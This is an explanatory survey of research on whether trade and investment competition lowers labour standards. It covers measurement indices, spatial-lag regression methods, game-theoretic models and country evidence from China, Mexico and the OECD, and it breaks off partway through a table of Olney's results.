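# Does trade competition drive a race to the bottom in labour standards? The empirical evidence

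## What a race to the bottom would be, and how labour standards are measured

A race to the bottom in labour standards occurs when governments weaken worker protections, or stop enforcing them, because competing countries have weaker ones. They do this to attract export orders or foreign direct investment (FDI), which is investment by a company in operations it owns or controls in another country. Researchers have had the data to test for such a race across many countries only since the mid-2000s, and they disagree about whether it has happened.

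The argument that trade competition lowers labour standards is far older than the data used to test it. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces its basic logic to the French statesman and financier Jacques Necker in 1788. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) recounts how, in 1831, wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England passed a resolution against a proposed eleven-hour day, a ban on night work for children and a minimum working age of nine, arguing that higher prices would lose them trade to foreign rivals. Charles Hindley, a Member of Parliament who wanted the law, told a Royal Commission that countries should address this competition by settling labour conditions by treaty, as they had the slave trade. Governments founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 as part of the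 Versailles peace settlement, partly because of the same worry. Trade unions have since pressed for "social clauses", which tie trade rights to basic labour standards. They have not yet got one into the multilateral trade agreements, though many bilateral and regional deals now contain labour provisions.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The preamble to the ILO's constitution states that the "failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to other nations that want to improve their own. This concerns governments that want to raise standards but are afraid to, whereas in a race to the bottom governments lower them. The wool manufacturers of 1831 were in the same position, since they were fighting a new law and had no old one to repeal.

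Regulatory chill occurs when governments fail to raise standards because their competitors have not raised theirs. A 1906 treaty conference at Berne was a fairly pure case. The delegates wanted to ban white phosphorus from match-making because it killed the body tissue of workers who handled it. Japan, a large manufacturer, stayed away and signalled that it would not ratify. Five other states then refused to sign, so competition kept them from raising their standards even though no country lowered its own.

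In a race to the bottom, labour standards fall in response to lower standards among competitors. If twenty governments weaken unions in the same decade because each has had a debt crisis, average standards fall, but this is not a race to the bottom because the governments are not responding to each other.

Standards could also converge in the middle, with strict countries loosening theirs and lax countries tightening theirs while the average hardly changes. Workers in the strict countries would experience this as a race to the bottom, even though standards were rising in the lax ones.

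Finally, in a climb to the top, standards rise because of trade or foreign investment. One route is the California effect, in which exporting countries move towards the standards of the countries they sell to. The political scientist David Vogel coined the term in 1995 to describe the spread of car emissions standards. California was so large a market that carmakers elsewhere had to meet its strict limits, and other American states and eventually much of Europe followed. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) apply the idea to labour in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, and warn that the same effect could lower standards in a country that sells mainly to lax markets.

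Chill is the hardest of these to detect, because it consists of governments not passing laws they would otherwise have passed. Two legal scholars, Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin, concluded in 1998 that nobody could prove it empirically. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think an indirect test is possible. If governments tend to improve their treatment of unions when their main competitors do, then a lack of improvement among competitors probably explains some of the cases in which a government did not improve. This inference assumes that unions and their allies are always pushing for more and that fear of losing competitiveness is what holds governments back.

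### Collective rights and working conditions

In 1998 the ILO's member states adopted a declaration that named four core labour standards: freedom of association and the right to bargain collectively, and the elimination of forced labour, child labour and discrimination. They added a safe and healthy working environment in 2022. The declaration commits every member, including those that never ratified the underlying conventions, but the ILO has few direct means of enforcing it.

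Most cross-country research covers only the first of the 1998 standards, the collective rights to form unions, bargain and strike. Working conditions (safety, hours, facilities and treatment at the workplace) are a separate matter. Mosley, in *Labor Rights and Multinational Production*, notes that the collective rights are commonly called "core" standards, while such things as wages, overtime pay and occupational safety are called "cash" standards. Zandvliet uses lawyers' terms, calling the collective rights procedural because they govern how workers and employers reach a bargain, and minimum wages, limits on hours and safety rules substantive because they fix part of the result.

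Researchers prefer to measure collective rights for practical reasons. They don't have to decide what an acceptable wage or working week would be in a poor country, and they avoid wage and hours data that are hard to compare across borders. But their scores don't directly measure pay or working conditions. Mosley assumes a positive but imperfect correlation between union rights and better pay and conditions. This assumption has decent support; for example, union members earn higher wages in a range of countries. Still, if a government tightened fire inspections in the same year that it jailed union organisers, an index of collective rights would record only the arrests.

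### The main index, step by step

Much of the literature relies on an index based on David Kucera's 2002 list of 37 types of violation of collective labour rights. Layna Mosley and Saika Uno then used the list to score countries for every year from 1985 to 2002.

For each country and year, they read the US State Department's annual human rights report, the reports of two ILO supervisory committees, and the yearly survey of violations by the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, now part of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, point out that these sources have different vantage points. The ILO committees work from governments' submissions about complaints that unions and other workers' organisations have filed, and independent experts review those submissions. The union survey records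 murders, disappearances and detentions as well as legal barriers to organising.

The coders next went through the 37 types and gave each a 1 if the reports contained one or more instances and a 0 if they contained none. The types fall into six categories:

- five concern basic liberties, such as the murder or arrest of organisers and the seizure of union property;
- fourteen concern the right to set up and join unions;
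- four concern other union activities, such as electing leaders freely or taking part in politics;
- eight concern collective bargaining;
- five concern the right to strike;
- one concerns export processing zones, areas where governments offer exporters special rules.

Each 1 is then multiplied by a weight for severity. Three conditions that eliminate a right have a weight of 10: a general ban on unions, a general ban on collective bargaining, and the absence of unions because society has broken down. The rest have weights from 1 to 2. The murder of a union member and restricted rights in an export processing zone each have a weight of 2, and dismissal for union activity has a weight of 1.5. The weights are debatable but have little effect on the overall index. When Greenhill and colleagues recalculated it without weights, it had a correlation of 0.87 with the weighted version among developing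 countries.

The rule that each type of violation counts once matters more, because a year with one murdered organiser gets the same mark as a year with dozens. In its survey for 2007, the ITUC documented the deaths of 144 trade unionists and more than 8,000 union-related dismissals, with the most killings in Colombia.

A country's total is the sum of its weighted marks, and a higher total is worse. No country has violations of every type, and the highest totals are in the mid-30s. Greenhill and colleagues split the total into two scores and reversed both, so that a higher number means more respect for workers' rights. Their score for laws covers 21 of the 37 types and runs from 0 to 28.5. Their score for practices covers the other 16 and runs from 0 to 27.5. The published weights add up to 51 for laws and 35.5 for practices, so each scale's range was probably set by the worst total any country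 reached, not the worst possible. In 2002 Thailand scored 21 for laws and Egypt 12.5. The averages in the data are about 22.9 for laws and 22.5 for practices, so the typical country has much more room to fall than to rise on both scales.

The division between laws and practices is rough, and the practices score covers more than lax enforcement. A government loses marks under practices if it sets wages unilaterally, or if its statutes neither forbid collective bargaining nor grant a right to it. The score also counts the killing and arrest of organisers, sometimes by the state itself. Davies and Vadlamannati, like many readers of this literature, nonetheless treat "practices" and "enforcement" as the same thing.

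The scores for labour laws and labour practices are only weakly correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that one is no guide to the other. Greenhill and colleagues report 0.27, and Davies and Vadlamannati, with a sample of 148 countries, report 0.20. Squared, those figures mean that a country's laws account for about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in its practices. Part of the gap arises because many governments pass good labour codes that they cannot or will not apply. Part of it may be an artefact of measurement, because a government that bans unions outright leaves few organisers to dismiss, and so fewer violations to record. Studies of statutes and studies of recorded violations therefore measure largely different things.

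### Other indices, and how far they reach

Mosley and Uno's series stops in 2002. For later years, researchers usually use WorkR, which covers seven labour rights in law and in practice (Barry, Cingranelli and Clay 2021, *WorkR Dataset*). WorkR has five grades for union rights in practice, from no protection to full protection. These grades are coarse, because a country can harass its unions considerably more than before and keep the same grade, and a change of one grade is a quarter of the whole scale. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi ran their tests on both datasets because Mosley and Uno's is more detailed and WorkR covers later years.

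The WorkR team's interest in broad coverage over many years carries over into CIRIGHTS, a larger human rights dataset that David Cingranelli co-leads. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg (QoG) redistributes two of the CIRIGHTS labour indices. *Worker Rights Practices* adds up scores for seven items: unions, bargaining, working hours, forced labour, children's rights, the minimum wage and occupational safety. *Worker Rights Laws* is its counterpart for legislation. Because both sums mix collective rights with working conditions, progress on child labour could mask a clampdown on unions.

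The ILO now produces an indicator for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, number 8.8.2, which covers only freedom of association and collective bargaining. Sources present its scale in opposite directions, so a reader who doesn't check could mistake the worst performers for the best. In *Labour rights compliance*, an indicator page that draws on the ILO's statistics, 0 is the best possible score and 10 the worst. Our World in Data's *Level of national compliance with labor rights* (2025) uses higher values for better compliance.

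| Index | What it scores | Scale | Years | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley and Uno, laws | 21 types of legal restriction on unions, bargaining and strikes | 0 to 28.5, high is good | 1985–2002 | Greenhill and colleagues |
| Mosley and Uno, practices | 16 types of recorded violation | 0 to 27.5, high is good | 1985–2002 | Greenhill and colleagues |
| WorkR, union rights | Association and bargaining in practice | 0 to 4, high is good | 1994–2010 | Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi |
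| CIRIGHTS, laws | Seven rights, collective and individual | 0 to 14, high is good | 1994–2022 | QoG |
| ILO indicator 8.8.2 | Association and bargaining, from ILO texts and national law | 0 to 10, high is good (the reverse in *Labour rights compliance*) | 2015–2023 | Our World in Data |

Since 2020, the WageIndicator Foundation and the Centre for Labour Research have also published an index that compares countries only on their labour laws. The second edition, *Labour Rights Index 2022* (2022), covers 135 countries. Such an index can show whether governments are rewriting their labour codes, but not whether they have stopped applying them.

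### The recorded fall

The scores have fallen. On Mosley and Uno's index, the median scores for both laws and practices in developing countries were lower in 2002 than in 1985, and Greenhill and colleagues also find a slight decline among the rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Davies and Vadlamannati, using the same index, describe the downward trend as noticeable and find that practices fell fastest. The fall is steeper when they weight countries by the size of their economies, so larger economies must on the whole have declined more than smaller ones. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi plot this index alongside WorkR, which adds the later years, and conclude that conditions deteriorated in many countries between 1985 and 2010.

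Because each type of violation counts once, a falling score means that the reports contained more kinds of violation than before, not necessarily more dismissals or arrests. Researchers disagree about whether workers' treatment really worsened by that much or the reports became more thorough.

The trend since 2010 is less clear. Binghamton University, where Cingranelli teaches, summarises recent CIRIGHTS results by calling worker rights among the least protected human rights in the world. But a low level of protection is compatible with any of the four outcomes.

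### The statistical tools

The main cross-country studies use panel regression. A panel is a table with one row for each country in each year. Greenhill and colleagues, for instance, use a panel of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. A regression finds the equation that best predicts one column, here the labour score, from others such as income, democracy, trade and FDI. Each of these other columns has a coefficient, which is the change in the score associated with a one-unit rise in that column when the rest are held constant. By convention, researchers call a coefficient statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than one time in twenty.

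Without further adjustment, the regression would mostly compare countries that differ in many unmeasured ways. Country effects deal with this by giving each country its own baseline, so that each country is compared with itself in other years. Year effects remove whatever is common to all countries in a given year, such as a world recession. They may also remove something the researcher wants to keep, since a race to the bottom that lowered standards in every country at once would look like a common movement. Researchers differ over whether to include them.

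Reverse causation is another problem. If union rights in Vietnam and Cambodia deteriorate together, Vietnam may be following Cambodia, Cambodia may be following Vietnam, or each may be responding to the other. Importing firms may also avoid countries with bad records, in which case labour standards are affecting trade. Using last year's values to predict this year's score helps a little, but not when governments act on what they expect their rivals to do.

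The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and has no other path to the effect. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use the ideology and level of democracy of competitor governments. A change of government in a rival country should alter how that country treats its unions, and presumably has no direct effect on union rights at home. They then use only the part of the rivals' scores that the rivals' own politics can predict. The instrument fails if the same political shift affects a whole region, because it then influences both countries directly. Greenhill and colleagues faced the problem that buyers choose their suppliers, so they replaced actual exports with the exports predicted from distance, the size of the two economies, a shared language and similar facts that labour rights could hardly have caused.

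What remains is to put "the standards of a country's competitors" into the equation as a single number. That number is the spatial lag, a weighted average of other countries' scores (some researchers use a weighted sum whose weights need not add up to one). A typical equation is

$$L_{i,t} = \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij,t}\, L_{j,t} + \beta X_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where L is the labour score of country i in year t, the sum runs over every other country j, and w is the weight that country j has for country i. X stands for the controls such as income and democracy, α for the country effects, τ for the year effects and ε for whatever is left over. The coefficient of interest is ρ, which measures how strongly a country's score moves with those of the others.

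Suppose a country has two competitors, one with an economy three times the size of the other, so that weighting by size gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the large competitor scores 20 and the small one 12, the spatial lag is 18. If the large competitor's score then drops to 16, the lag falls to 15, and with a ρ of 0.4 the country's own score would be expected to fall by 1.2 points. If the small competitor's score had dropped by four points instead, the expected fall would have been 0.4 points.

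The results therefore depend much on the weights, which researchers must choose themselves. Davies and Vadlamannati weight mainly by gross domestic product, on the reasoning that governments competing for investment watch the big economies. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi weight by export competition, the degree to which two countries sell similar goods on world markets, and by how much of those goods the competitor sells. Greenhill and colleagues replace competitors with customers, each weighted by its share of the country's exports, so the same calculation tests for the California effect. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo sent 68 per cent of its exports to Belgium, and its customers' average score for laws was 27.4, compared with its own score of 10.25.

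A positive ρ means that countries follow one another, whether up or down. Davies and Vadlamannati therefore also consider the falling trend in standards before describing their result as a race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for downward movement directly. They kept only the cases in which the competitors' combined score had fallen since the year before, and tested whether the country's own score then fell too.

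## Why competing governments might cut standards, and when theory says they would not

A positive ρ shows that governments follow one another, but not why they do or whether trade started it. Economists have approached both questions with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose two similar countries sew the same shirts for the same foreign buyers, and each government either protects unions or represses them. If both protect unions, they share the factories equally, and each government values the result at 3. If both repress them, the split is the same but workers are worse off, so each government values the result at 2. If only one represses, most of the factories move there, which gives that government 4 and the other 1. Each government does better by repressing, whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Both therefore repress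 and get 2, though both would get 3 if both protected unions. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty of the kind Charles Hindley had in mind would solve it if each government could check that the other was complying.

The result depends on the payoffs. If factories rarely move, because they need a port or a trained workforce, a government that represses alone might get 2.8 and one that protects alone 2.5. Protecting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no race. If a government that represses alone gets 2.8 but one that protects alone still gets only 1, each government wants to do what the other does. It is then stable for both to protect or for both to repress, and which outcome they reach may depend on history.

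Whether governments race to cut standards depends on the payoffs they expect. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that a race could happen even if lower standards attract no investment, as long as politicians believe they do.

### The slope and the shift

Standards come in degrees, so formal models replace the yes-or-no choice with a reaction function. This gives the standard that a government would choose for every standard its rival might have. For example:

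$$L = a + 0.5 \times L_{\text{rival}}$$

Here *a* stands for everything else that shapes the choice, such as the strength of unions or the party in office. If *a* is 5 in both countries, both settle at 10, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If *a* falls to 4 in both, each government first cuts its standard to 9 (4 plus half of 10), then to 8.5, then to 8.25, and they settle at 8. The one-point fall in *a* lowers standards by two points, one of them because the governments react to each other.

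The slope is 0.5 before and after the fall, and it would still be 0.5 if a rose to 6 and both countries' standards rose to 12. The slope therefore shows that the countries follow each other, but only a shift in a can show that globalisation lowers standards.

Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, raise this objection to earlier studies that estimate how strongly one country's standards respond to another's, including that of Davies and Vadlamannati. Davies and Vadlamannati partly anticipate it by also pointing to the recorded decline in standards in many countries. But something other than trade could have caused that decline.

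The result also depends on whether a shifts everywhere or in one place. If a falls from 5 to 4 in a single country after a coup, that country settles at about 8.7 and its rival at about 9.3. The rival has lowered its standards in response to a competitor's cut, which is a small race to the bottom, even though trade is no freer than before. A positive slope is therefore good evidence that a cut in one country can spread, but poor evidence that globalisation caused the first cut.

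A positive slope can also arise without competition for business. Davies and Vadlamannati mention yardstick competition, in which workers see better treatment in other countries and demand the same at home. Governments would then follow each other's standards even if no factory could move.

### Bargaining rights when firms can go elsewhere

Davies and Vadlamannati's 2013 journal article includes a model of why the slope might be positive. As Im and McLaren summarise it, each host government decides how much power local unions have in bargaining with multinationals. Stronger unions win higher wages from each firm that comes, but some firms go to a rival country instead. The rival's government then has more firms to bargain with, and so more reason to strengthen its own unions. Such standards are strategic complements, meaning that a rise in one country gives others more reason to raise theirs,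 and a fall gives them more reason to cut. The model holds the degree of globalisation fixed, so it can explain the slope but not a shift.

Im and McLaren built their model to study the shift. Its events happen in this order:

1. Each host government sets β, the share of a firm's surplus that its workers can win. Laws that make it easier to form a union or to strike, or harder to replace strikers, raise β.
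2. Firms decide whether to enter the industry, and those that do pay a fixed cost.
3. Each firm learns what it would cost to set up in each country, which differs from firm to firm. It picks one host and spends the money.
4. The firm bargains with its workers there, and then produces.

By the last stage, the firm can't recover what it has spent. It bargains with its workers over its quasi-rent, π, which is what it earns above its running costs. Workers get βπ and the firm keeps (1 − β)π. Firms foresee this in stage 3, so they choose the country where (1 − β)π minus the set-up cost is highest.

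Suppose π is $10 million and β is 0.2, so workers get $2 million from each firm. Set-up costs vary at random within a band $5 million wide. One government then raises β to 0.25 while the others keep it at 0.2. Its workers now get $2.5 million from each firm that still comes, and each of those firms keeps $0.5 million less. Ignoring knock-on effects on prices and the number of firms, Im and McLaren's formula for firms' choices gives the following results.

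| Number of similar host countries | Share of its firms the country loses | Change in its workers' total gain from bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | +1% |
| 5 | 41% | −26% |
| 10 | 65% | −56% |

With more host countries, a firm is more likely to find another that suits it almost as well, so the same half-million dollars drives away a larger share of firms.

The best β for a government comes from balancing a gain against a loss. A country with 1/N of the world's firms gains π/N for each unit by which it raises β. But it also loses a fraction π/s of the world's firms, where s is the width of the band of set-up costs, and each lost firm takes βπ with it. If one again ignores the knock-on effects, these are equal when

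$$\beta = \frac{s}{N\pi}$$

In the example, this gives a β of 0.25 with two hosts, 0.10 with five and 0.05 with ten. Im and McLaren's full calculation includes the effects on prices, firms' earnings and entry, and they prove that β still goes to zero as the number of similar hosts grows without limit. The proof covers only that limit, so it doesn't show how much damage the tenth or twentieth host does.

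In this model, cheaper offshoring doesn't change the β that governments choose. This is surprising, because critics usually argue that easier offshoring makes governments more afraid of losing firms. When moving work abroad becomes cheaper, production costs fall, and prices fall in the same proportion because firms add a constant percentage mark-up. Consumers spend a fixed share of their income on these products, so they buy more for the same money, and each firm's profit π doesn't change. The number of hosts and the spread of set-up costs don't change either. Because goods are cheaper, the wages that workers gain through bargaining and the wages they lose when a firm leaves both buy more, in equal proportion, so the government's best choice stays the same.

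Each firm moves more of its tasks to its host country, so multinationals account for a larger share of the host's economy while workers' rights stay the same.

The exact cancellation depends on convenient assumptions about mark-ups and spending. Under other assumptions, β would probably rise or fall somewhat. A more serious limitation is that bargaining rights in this model serve only to transfer income from foreign firms to local workers, so a closed economy would have no use for them. Real governments also restrict unions to please domestic employers or because the unions support the opposition, and trade may have little effect on either motive.

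Im and McLaren acknowledge that their model is arguably biased towards finding a race to the bottom, because in it stronger labour rights can only deter firms. They cite earlier researchers who argue that strong rights can attract multinationals by helping to create a skilled workforce or by improving a company's image with consumers. In their empirical tests, Im and McLaren found little sign that globalisation strengthens or weakens labour rights.

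### Working conditions and who pays for them

Better bargaining rights mostly transfer money from firms to workers, whereas rest breaks and fire precautions use up labour and money. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, model the two kinds of standard separately.

They consider only improvements that workers like but that reduce output, which excludes changes such as better lighting that can also raise output. Employers compete for workers by offering a mix of pay and conditions. As workers become richer, they give more weight to conditions, just as richer people spend more on comfort.

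In a closed economy, a 10 per cent improvement in conditions lowers output per worker, and therefore pay, by 10 per cent. Workers bear the whole cost, so employers already offer the mix of pay and conditions that workers prefer, and a government has no reason to require more. When countries open to trade, each specialises in the tasks it does best and incomes rise. Employers then offer better conditions even if no law requires them to.

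Governments set standards higher still, because foreigners now bear part of the cost. If one country's workers produce less per hour, their output becomes scarcer and its price rises, so their wages fall by less than their productivity. How much less depends on how easily firms can replace one country's labour with another's. If firms cut their relative use of a country's labour by 2 per cent when its relative cost rises by 1 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in conditions costs workers 0.75 per cent of their pay in a world of two countries. With ten countries it costs them 0.55 per cent, and however many join, never less than 0.5 per cent. Each government therefore sets standards above the efficient level, where the benefit to workers just covers the full cost to everyone. Each new country that specialises in different tasks raises incomes and standards again.

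Everything so far assumes that countries differ. Im and McLaren also consider one rich country that sends work to several poor ones whose workers are interchangeable. When the first poor country opens up, its conditions improve. Each similar country that joins afterwards pushes wages down, and a government that tightens its rules loses more work to the others. With very many such countries, the race to the bottom in this model returns pay and conditions to where they were before any of them began to trade, but no lower.

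This reassuring result depends on the assumption that employers in a closed economy give workers the conditions that workers would choose for themselves. This is plausible for rest breaks or bathrooms, which workers can judge within a week, but not for the structure of a building. When the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, it killed 1,136 workers, few of whom could have assessed the risk. If workers can't see a danger, employers choose too low a level of safety to begin with, and rules that look excessive in the model may be about right.

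The distinction between similar and different partners is easier to defend. Im and McLaren cite research on South Korea's sudden minimum wage increases in 2017 and 2018. Korean firms with foreign affiliates cut staff at home and moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia. In Im and McLaren's account, Mexico experienced opposite effects at nearly the same time. The North American Free Trade Agreement tied it to a much richer economy that did different work, which should have improved its labour conditions, while China's entry into the World Trade Organization exposed it to a close competitor, which should have worsened them. Im and McLaren cite scholars who describe both effects, but concede that nobody can prove causation in a case like this.

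### When size matters

A government can pass on costs in this way only if its country exports enough to affect prices. Chau and Kanbur's *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom* (2001; final version in *Economica*, 2006) examines what happens when exporters differ in size. It studies poor countries that compete to sell to rich ones, and quotes an example from the economist Kaushik Basu. In the 1990s, Pakistan, China, Indonesia, India and Thailand supplied 96.9 per cent of the soccer balls imported by the United States, which made none itself, so a country that lost orders would lose them to another developing country.

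Chau and Kanbur's model has two large exporters and many small ones, and each government picks a high or a low standard. A high standard benefits workers directly but raises labour costs, so the country exports less. They assume that at a given world price the cost outweighs the benefit. A high standard is therefore worth having only if the cut in exports raises the world price enough to make up for that loss.

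A small exporter can't affect the price, so it chooses the low standard whatever its competitors do. Its government is not responding to theirs, as it would in a race. A large exporter can affect the price, and the larger it is, the more it gains from a high standard.

Whether large exporters follow each other's changes in labour standards depends on how buyers respond to price. Suppose a country exports 6 units with a low standard and 5 with a high one. All other exporters, including one large rival, together supply 9 units if the rival has a low standard and 7 if it has a high one. The table shows how much the world price rises when the country switches to the high standard.

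| Buyers' demand | If the rival's standard is low (total falls from 15 to 14) | If the rival's standard is high (total falls from 13 to 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line: price equals 20 minus the total | 20% | 14% |
| Constant elasticity: buyers always spend the same sum | 7% | 8% |

With constant-elasticity demand, the country gains more from a high standard when its rival has one too. Standards are again strategic complements (the reaction function slopes upwards), and two large exporters of similar size may both end up with high standards or both with low ones, as in the version of the shirt game with two stable outcomes. With straight-line demand, the country gains more from a high standard when its rival's is low. Standards are then strategic substitutes (the reaction function slopes downwards), so one exporter may choose a high standard because the other hasn't.

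The same condition determines how large exporters respond as the number of small, low-standard exporters grows. They lower their standards if standards are complements, and have more reason to raise them if standards are substitutes. Competition from Honduras could therefore in principle lead India to improve its standards, but finding out whether it would requires estimating demand for the product. Both kinds of demand curve are common in economics textbooks, and Chau and Kanbur ask for such estimates commodity by commodity.

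They also consider whether two large exporters could agree to raise standards together. If both would otherwise choose low standards, an agreement can last when they are patient and of similar size, because a government that cheats gains briefly and then loses the higher price for good. If one is so large that it would choose a high standard anyway, the other cannot be held to an agreement, because a breakdown would return it to the outcome it likes best, in which it alone has low standards.

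Tariffs in rich countries could push standards in either direction. If the tariff is fixed before exporters choose their standards, it reduces what they could earn by undercutting each other and makes high standards more likely. If the importing country can adjust its tariff afterwards, it will raise the tariff to capture any price gain. Exporters who expect this have no reason to adopt high standards, so all choose low ones. Chau and Kanbur consider this second case more realistic.

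Probably few governments would legalise strikes to raise the price of their exports. But the government of a large exporting country might well notice that a reform had lost the country few orders, and that could influence its next decision much as a wish to raise export prices would.

### What the data should show

| Model | What drives the result | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Vadlamannati | Firms avoid strong unions, and rivals pick up the firms that leave | A country's standards fall when its rivals' standards fall |
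| Im and McLaren, bargaining rights | Firms choose among similar hosts before they bargain | Rights don't change as FDI grows, but weaken when many more hosts compete |
| Im and McLaren, working conditions | Richer workers want better conditions, and foreigners share the cost | Conditions improve when a country opens up, and worsen when similar countries join |
| Chau and Kanbur | Only large exporters can raise the world price | Countries with larger export shares have higher standards, and may follow or oppose one another depending on the product |

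Several of these predictions affect how researchers should build the spatial lag. If Im and McLaren are right about working conditions, similarity matters more than size, because a large economy that does different work raises standards and a close competitor lowers them. That favours weighting other economies by export competition rather than by size.

The usual equation also estimates a single ρ for all countries. In Chau and Kanbur's model, ρ would be zero for small exporters, positive for some large ones and negative for others. The average could be close to zero even if a few large exporters were cutting standards in response to each other.

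Some of the predictions are hard to test. Im and McLaren tested their model of bargaining rights but not their model of working conditions, because good internationally comparable data exist only for collective rights.

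## The case that competition pulls down laws and rights

Chan and Ross (2003), in *Racing to the bottom*, argue that poor countries compete mostly with each other, because they make the same labour-intensive goods for the same buyers. Their governments and employers hold on to cheap labour as an advantage, and workers see little of the growth that their exports bring. In their view, the usual picture of the social clause as something that rich countries want and poor countries resist hides this main contest. To end the race, they propose an agreement among poor countries to honour labour standards.

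### China as the floor

The case rests heavily on China and its rivalry with Mexico in the American clothing market, where each supplied about 15 per cent of imports around 2000. Chan (2003), in *A "Race to the Bottom"*, quotes the journalist William Greider's remark that China was "defining the bottom". In 1999 the legal minimum wage in the poor countries she compares was mostly $30 to $50 a month, and the American minimum was at least twenty times higher. Shenzhen's minimum, the highest in China, was $42, which was low enough to compete with Vietnam and Cambodia, where living costs were lower.

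Mexico's minimum wage was almost double Shenzhen's, and Chan thinks the gap pulled down Mexican pay. Real wages in Mexican manufacturing fell by 20 per cent in the 1990s. The ILO estimated that migrant workers in the clothing industry lost 28 per cent of their purchasing power between 1994 and 1999. Some factories left anyway, and the number of maquiladoras (assembly plants that produce for export) fell from 3,700 in 2000 to about 3,200 two years later.

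Chinese cities also compete with each other. Each sets its own minimum wage, which under national guidelines should be 40 to 60 per cent of the local average wage. All nine cities in Chan's table met the guideline in 1993. By 1999 Shenzhen's minimum had dropped from 40 per cent of the average to 23.8 per cent, while Chongqing, the inland city with the fewest links to world trade, was at 40 per cent. Chan concludes that the cities most open to foreign capital kept their minimum wages low to stay attractive to investors.

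But these minimum wages rose every year and roughly kept up with inflation. They fell as a share of the average wage because other urban wages grew faster. This is closer to regulatory chill than to a race to the bottom, since the cities could have afforded to raise the minimum in real terms but didn't. Actual pay was worse than the legal figures suggest. Chan's survey of the footwear industry found working days of about 11 hours, often with no days off. Workers lodged 51,000 complaints with the Shenzhen authorities in 2001, and 43 per cent of them concerned unpaid wages.

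Chan also explains how China could keep wages so low. Under the household registration (*hukou*) system, a migrant from the countryside needs a job and several permits to stay in a city. Many employers hold on to these papers or demand a deposit, so workers can't easily leave. Migrants can't bring their families either, so a factory that houses single women in dormitories only has to pay them enough to support themselves. In Mexico, many workers in the export plants support families, so they can't accept such low wages or work as much overtime.

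This explains well why Chinese labour was cheap, but the Chinese government created the registration system in the 1950s to run rationing in a planned economy, not in response to Mexico or anyone else. To show a race to the bottom, Chan and Ross would need evidence that other governments then lowered their standards because of China's. Falling wages in Mexico are weak evidence of this, since the peso's collapse at the end of 1994 would have cut real wages even without Chinese competition.

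*The China Road*, an article in *New Labor Forum* by a self-described critic of neoliberal globalisation, defends the view that suppressing workers' rights gives countries a competitive advantage. But it also notes that Mexico did very well against China in the American market from 1989 to 1998 and very badly in the following decade. China's labour was cheap in both decades, so something else must explain much of the change.

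Chan herself reports that Cambodia, Vietnam and Thailand were trying to attract buyers by improving labour standards, though she feared that Chinese competition would defeat these efforts. Her evidence ends in 2002, before China's Labour Contract Law of 2008 tightened the rules on contracts and dismissal.

### Exemptions in writing

Governments sometimes lower standards for exporters openly. Export processing zones typically offer exporters duty-free imports and tax breaks, and some countries also exempt firms in the zones from parts of ordinary labour law. Bangladesh, for example, kept trade unions out of its zones until a 2004 law provided for limited workers' associations.

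Such exemptions are unusually direct evidence of motive. A fall in a union rights index might reflect a government punishing its political opponents, but a rule that suspends union rights only for exporters is hard to explain except as a way to attract investors. A zone also lets a government undercut its rivals for the factories most likely to move without changing its national labour code, so a comparison of national codes could easily miss the undercutting.

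On Mosley and Uno's index, a government that took away union rights from every export worker in its zones would lose only two points out of a possible 86.5, unless the reports also recorded other kinds of violation.

Still, a zone on its own shows only that a government wants foreign factories. If zones were part of a race, countries would tend to introduce or widen exemptions soon after their closest competitors did.

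### Dismissal rules and American investment

Most of Chan's evidence is about wages in two countries. A more systematic test needs a standard that researchers can measure in many countries over many years. Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, uses rules on hiring and firing, as measured by the OECD's index of employment protection. The index combines 17 measures. Some cover dismissal, such as notice, severance pay and the procedure for contesting an unfair dismissal. Others cover temporary work, such as how many fixed-term contracts an employer may offer in a row. The index runs from 0 to 6, with higher numbers for stricter rules, and doesn't cover union rights or safety.

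The sample covers 26 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007. Together they received 78 per cent of American FDI in 2000. Scores ranged from 0.6 in Britain in the 1990s to 4.2 in Portugal in the late 1980s. The OECD average fell from 2.45 to 2.04 over the period.

Olney measures American companies' foreign investment by their foreign affiliates' sales, which he separates by destination. An affiliate that sells to local customers has to be near them, so its owner has little reason to move it when dismissal rules change. One that exports to neighbouring countries could be in any of several countries in the region. One that ships its output back to the United States is there mainly for low costs and could move almost anywhere. If dismissal rules affect where companies invest, the response should be strongest among affiliates that export to the United States.

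The table shows the percentage change in sales when employment protection becomes 1 per cent stricter. Both columns include country and year effects and controls such as the size of the economy, wages, taxes and investment risk. The second column uses the ruling party's ideology and strength, and the share of workers in unions, as instruments.

| Where affiliates sell | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
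|---|---|---|
| All destinations | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Host country | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Other foreign countries | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| United States | −0.80 | −2.38 |

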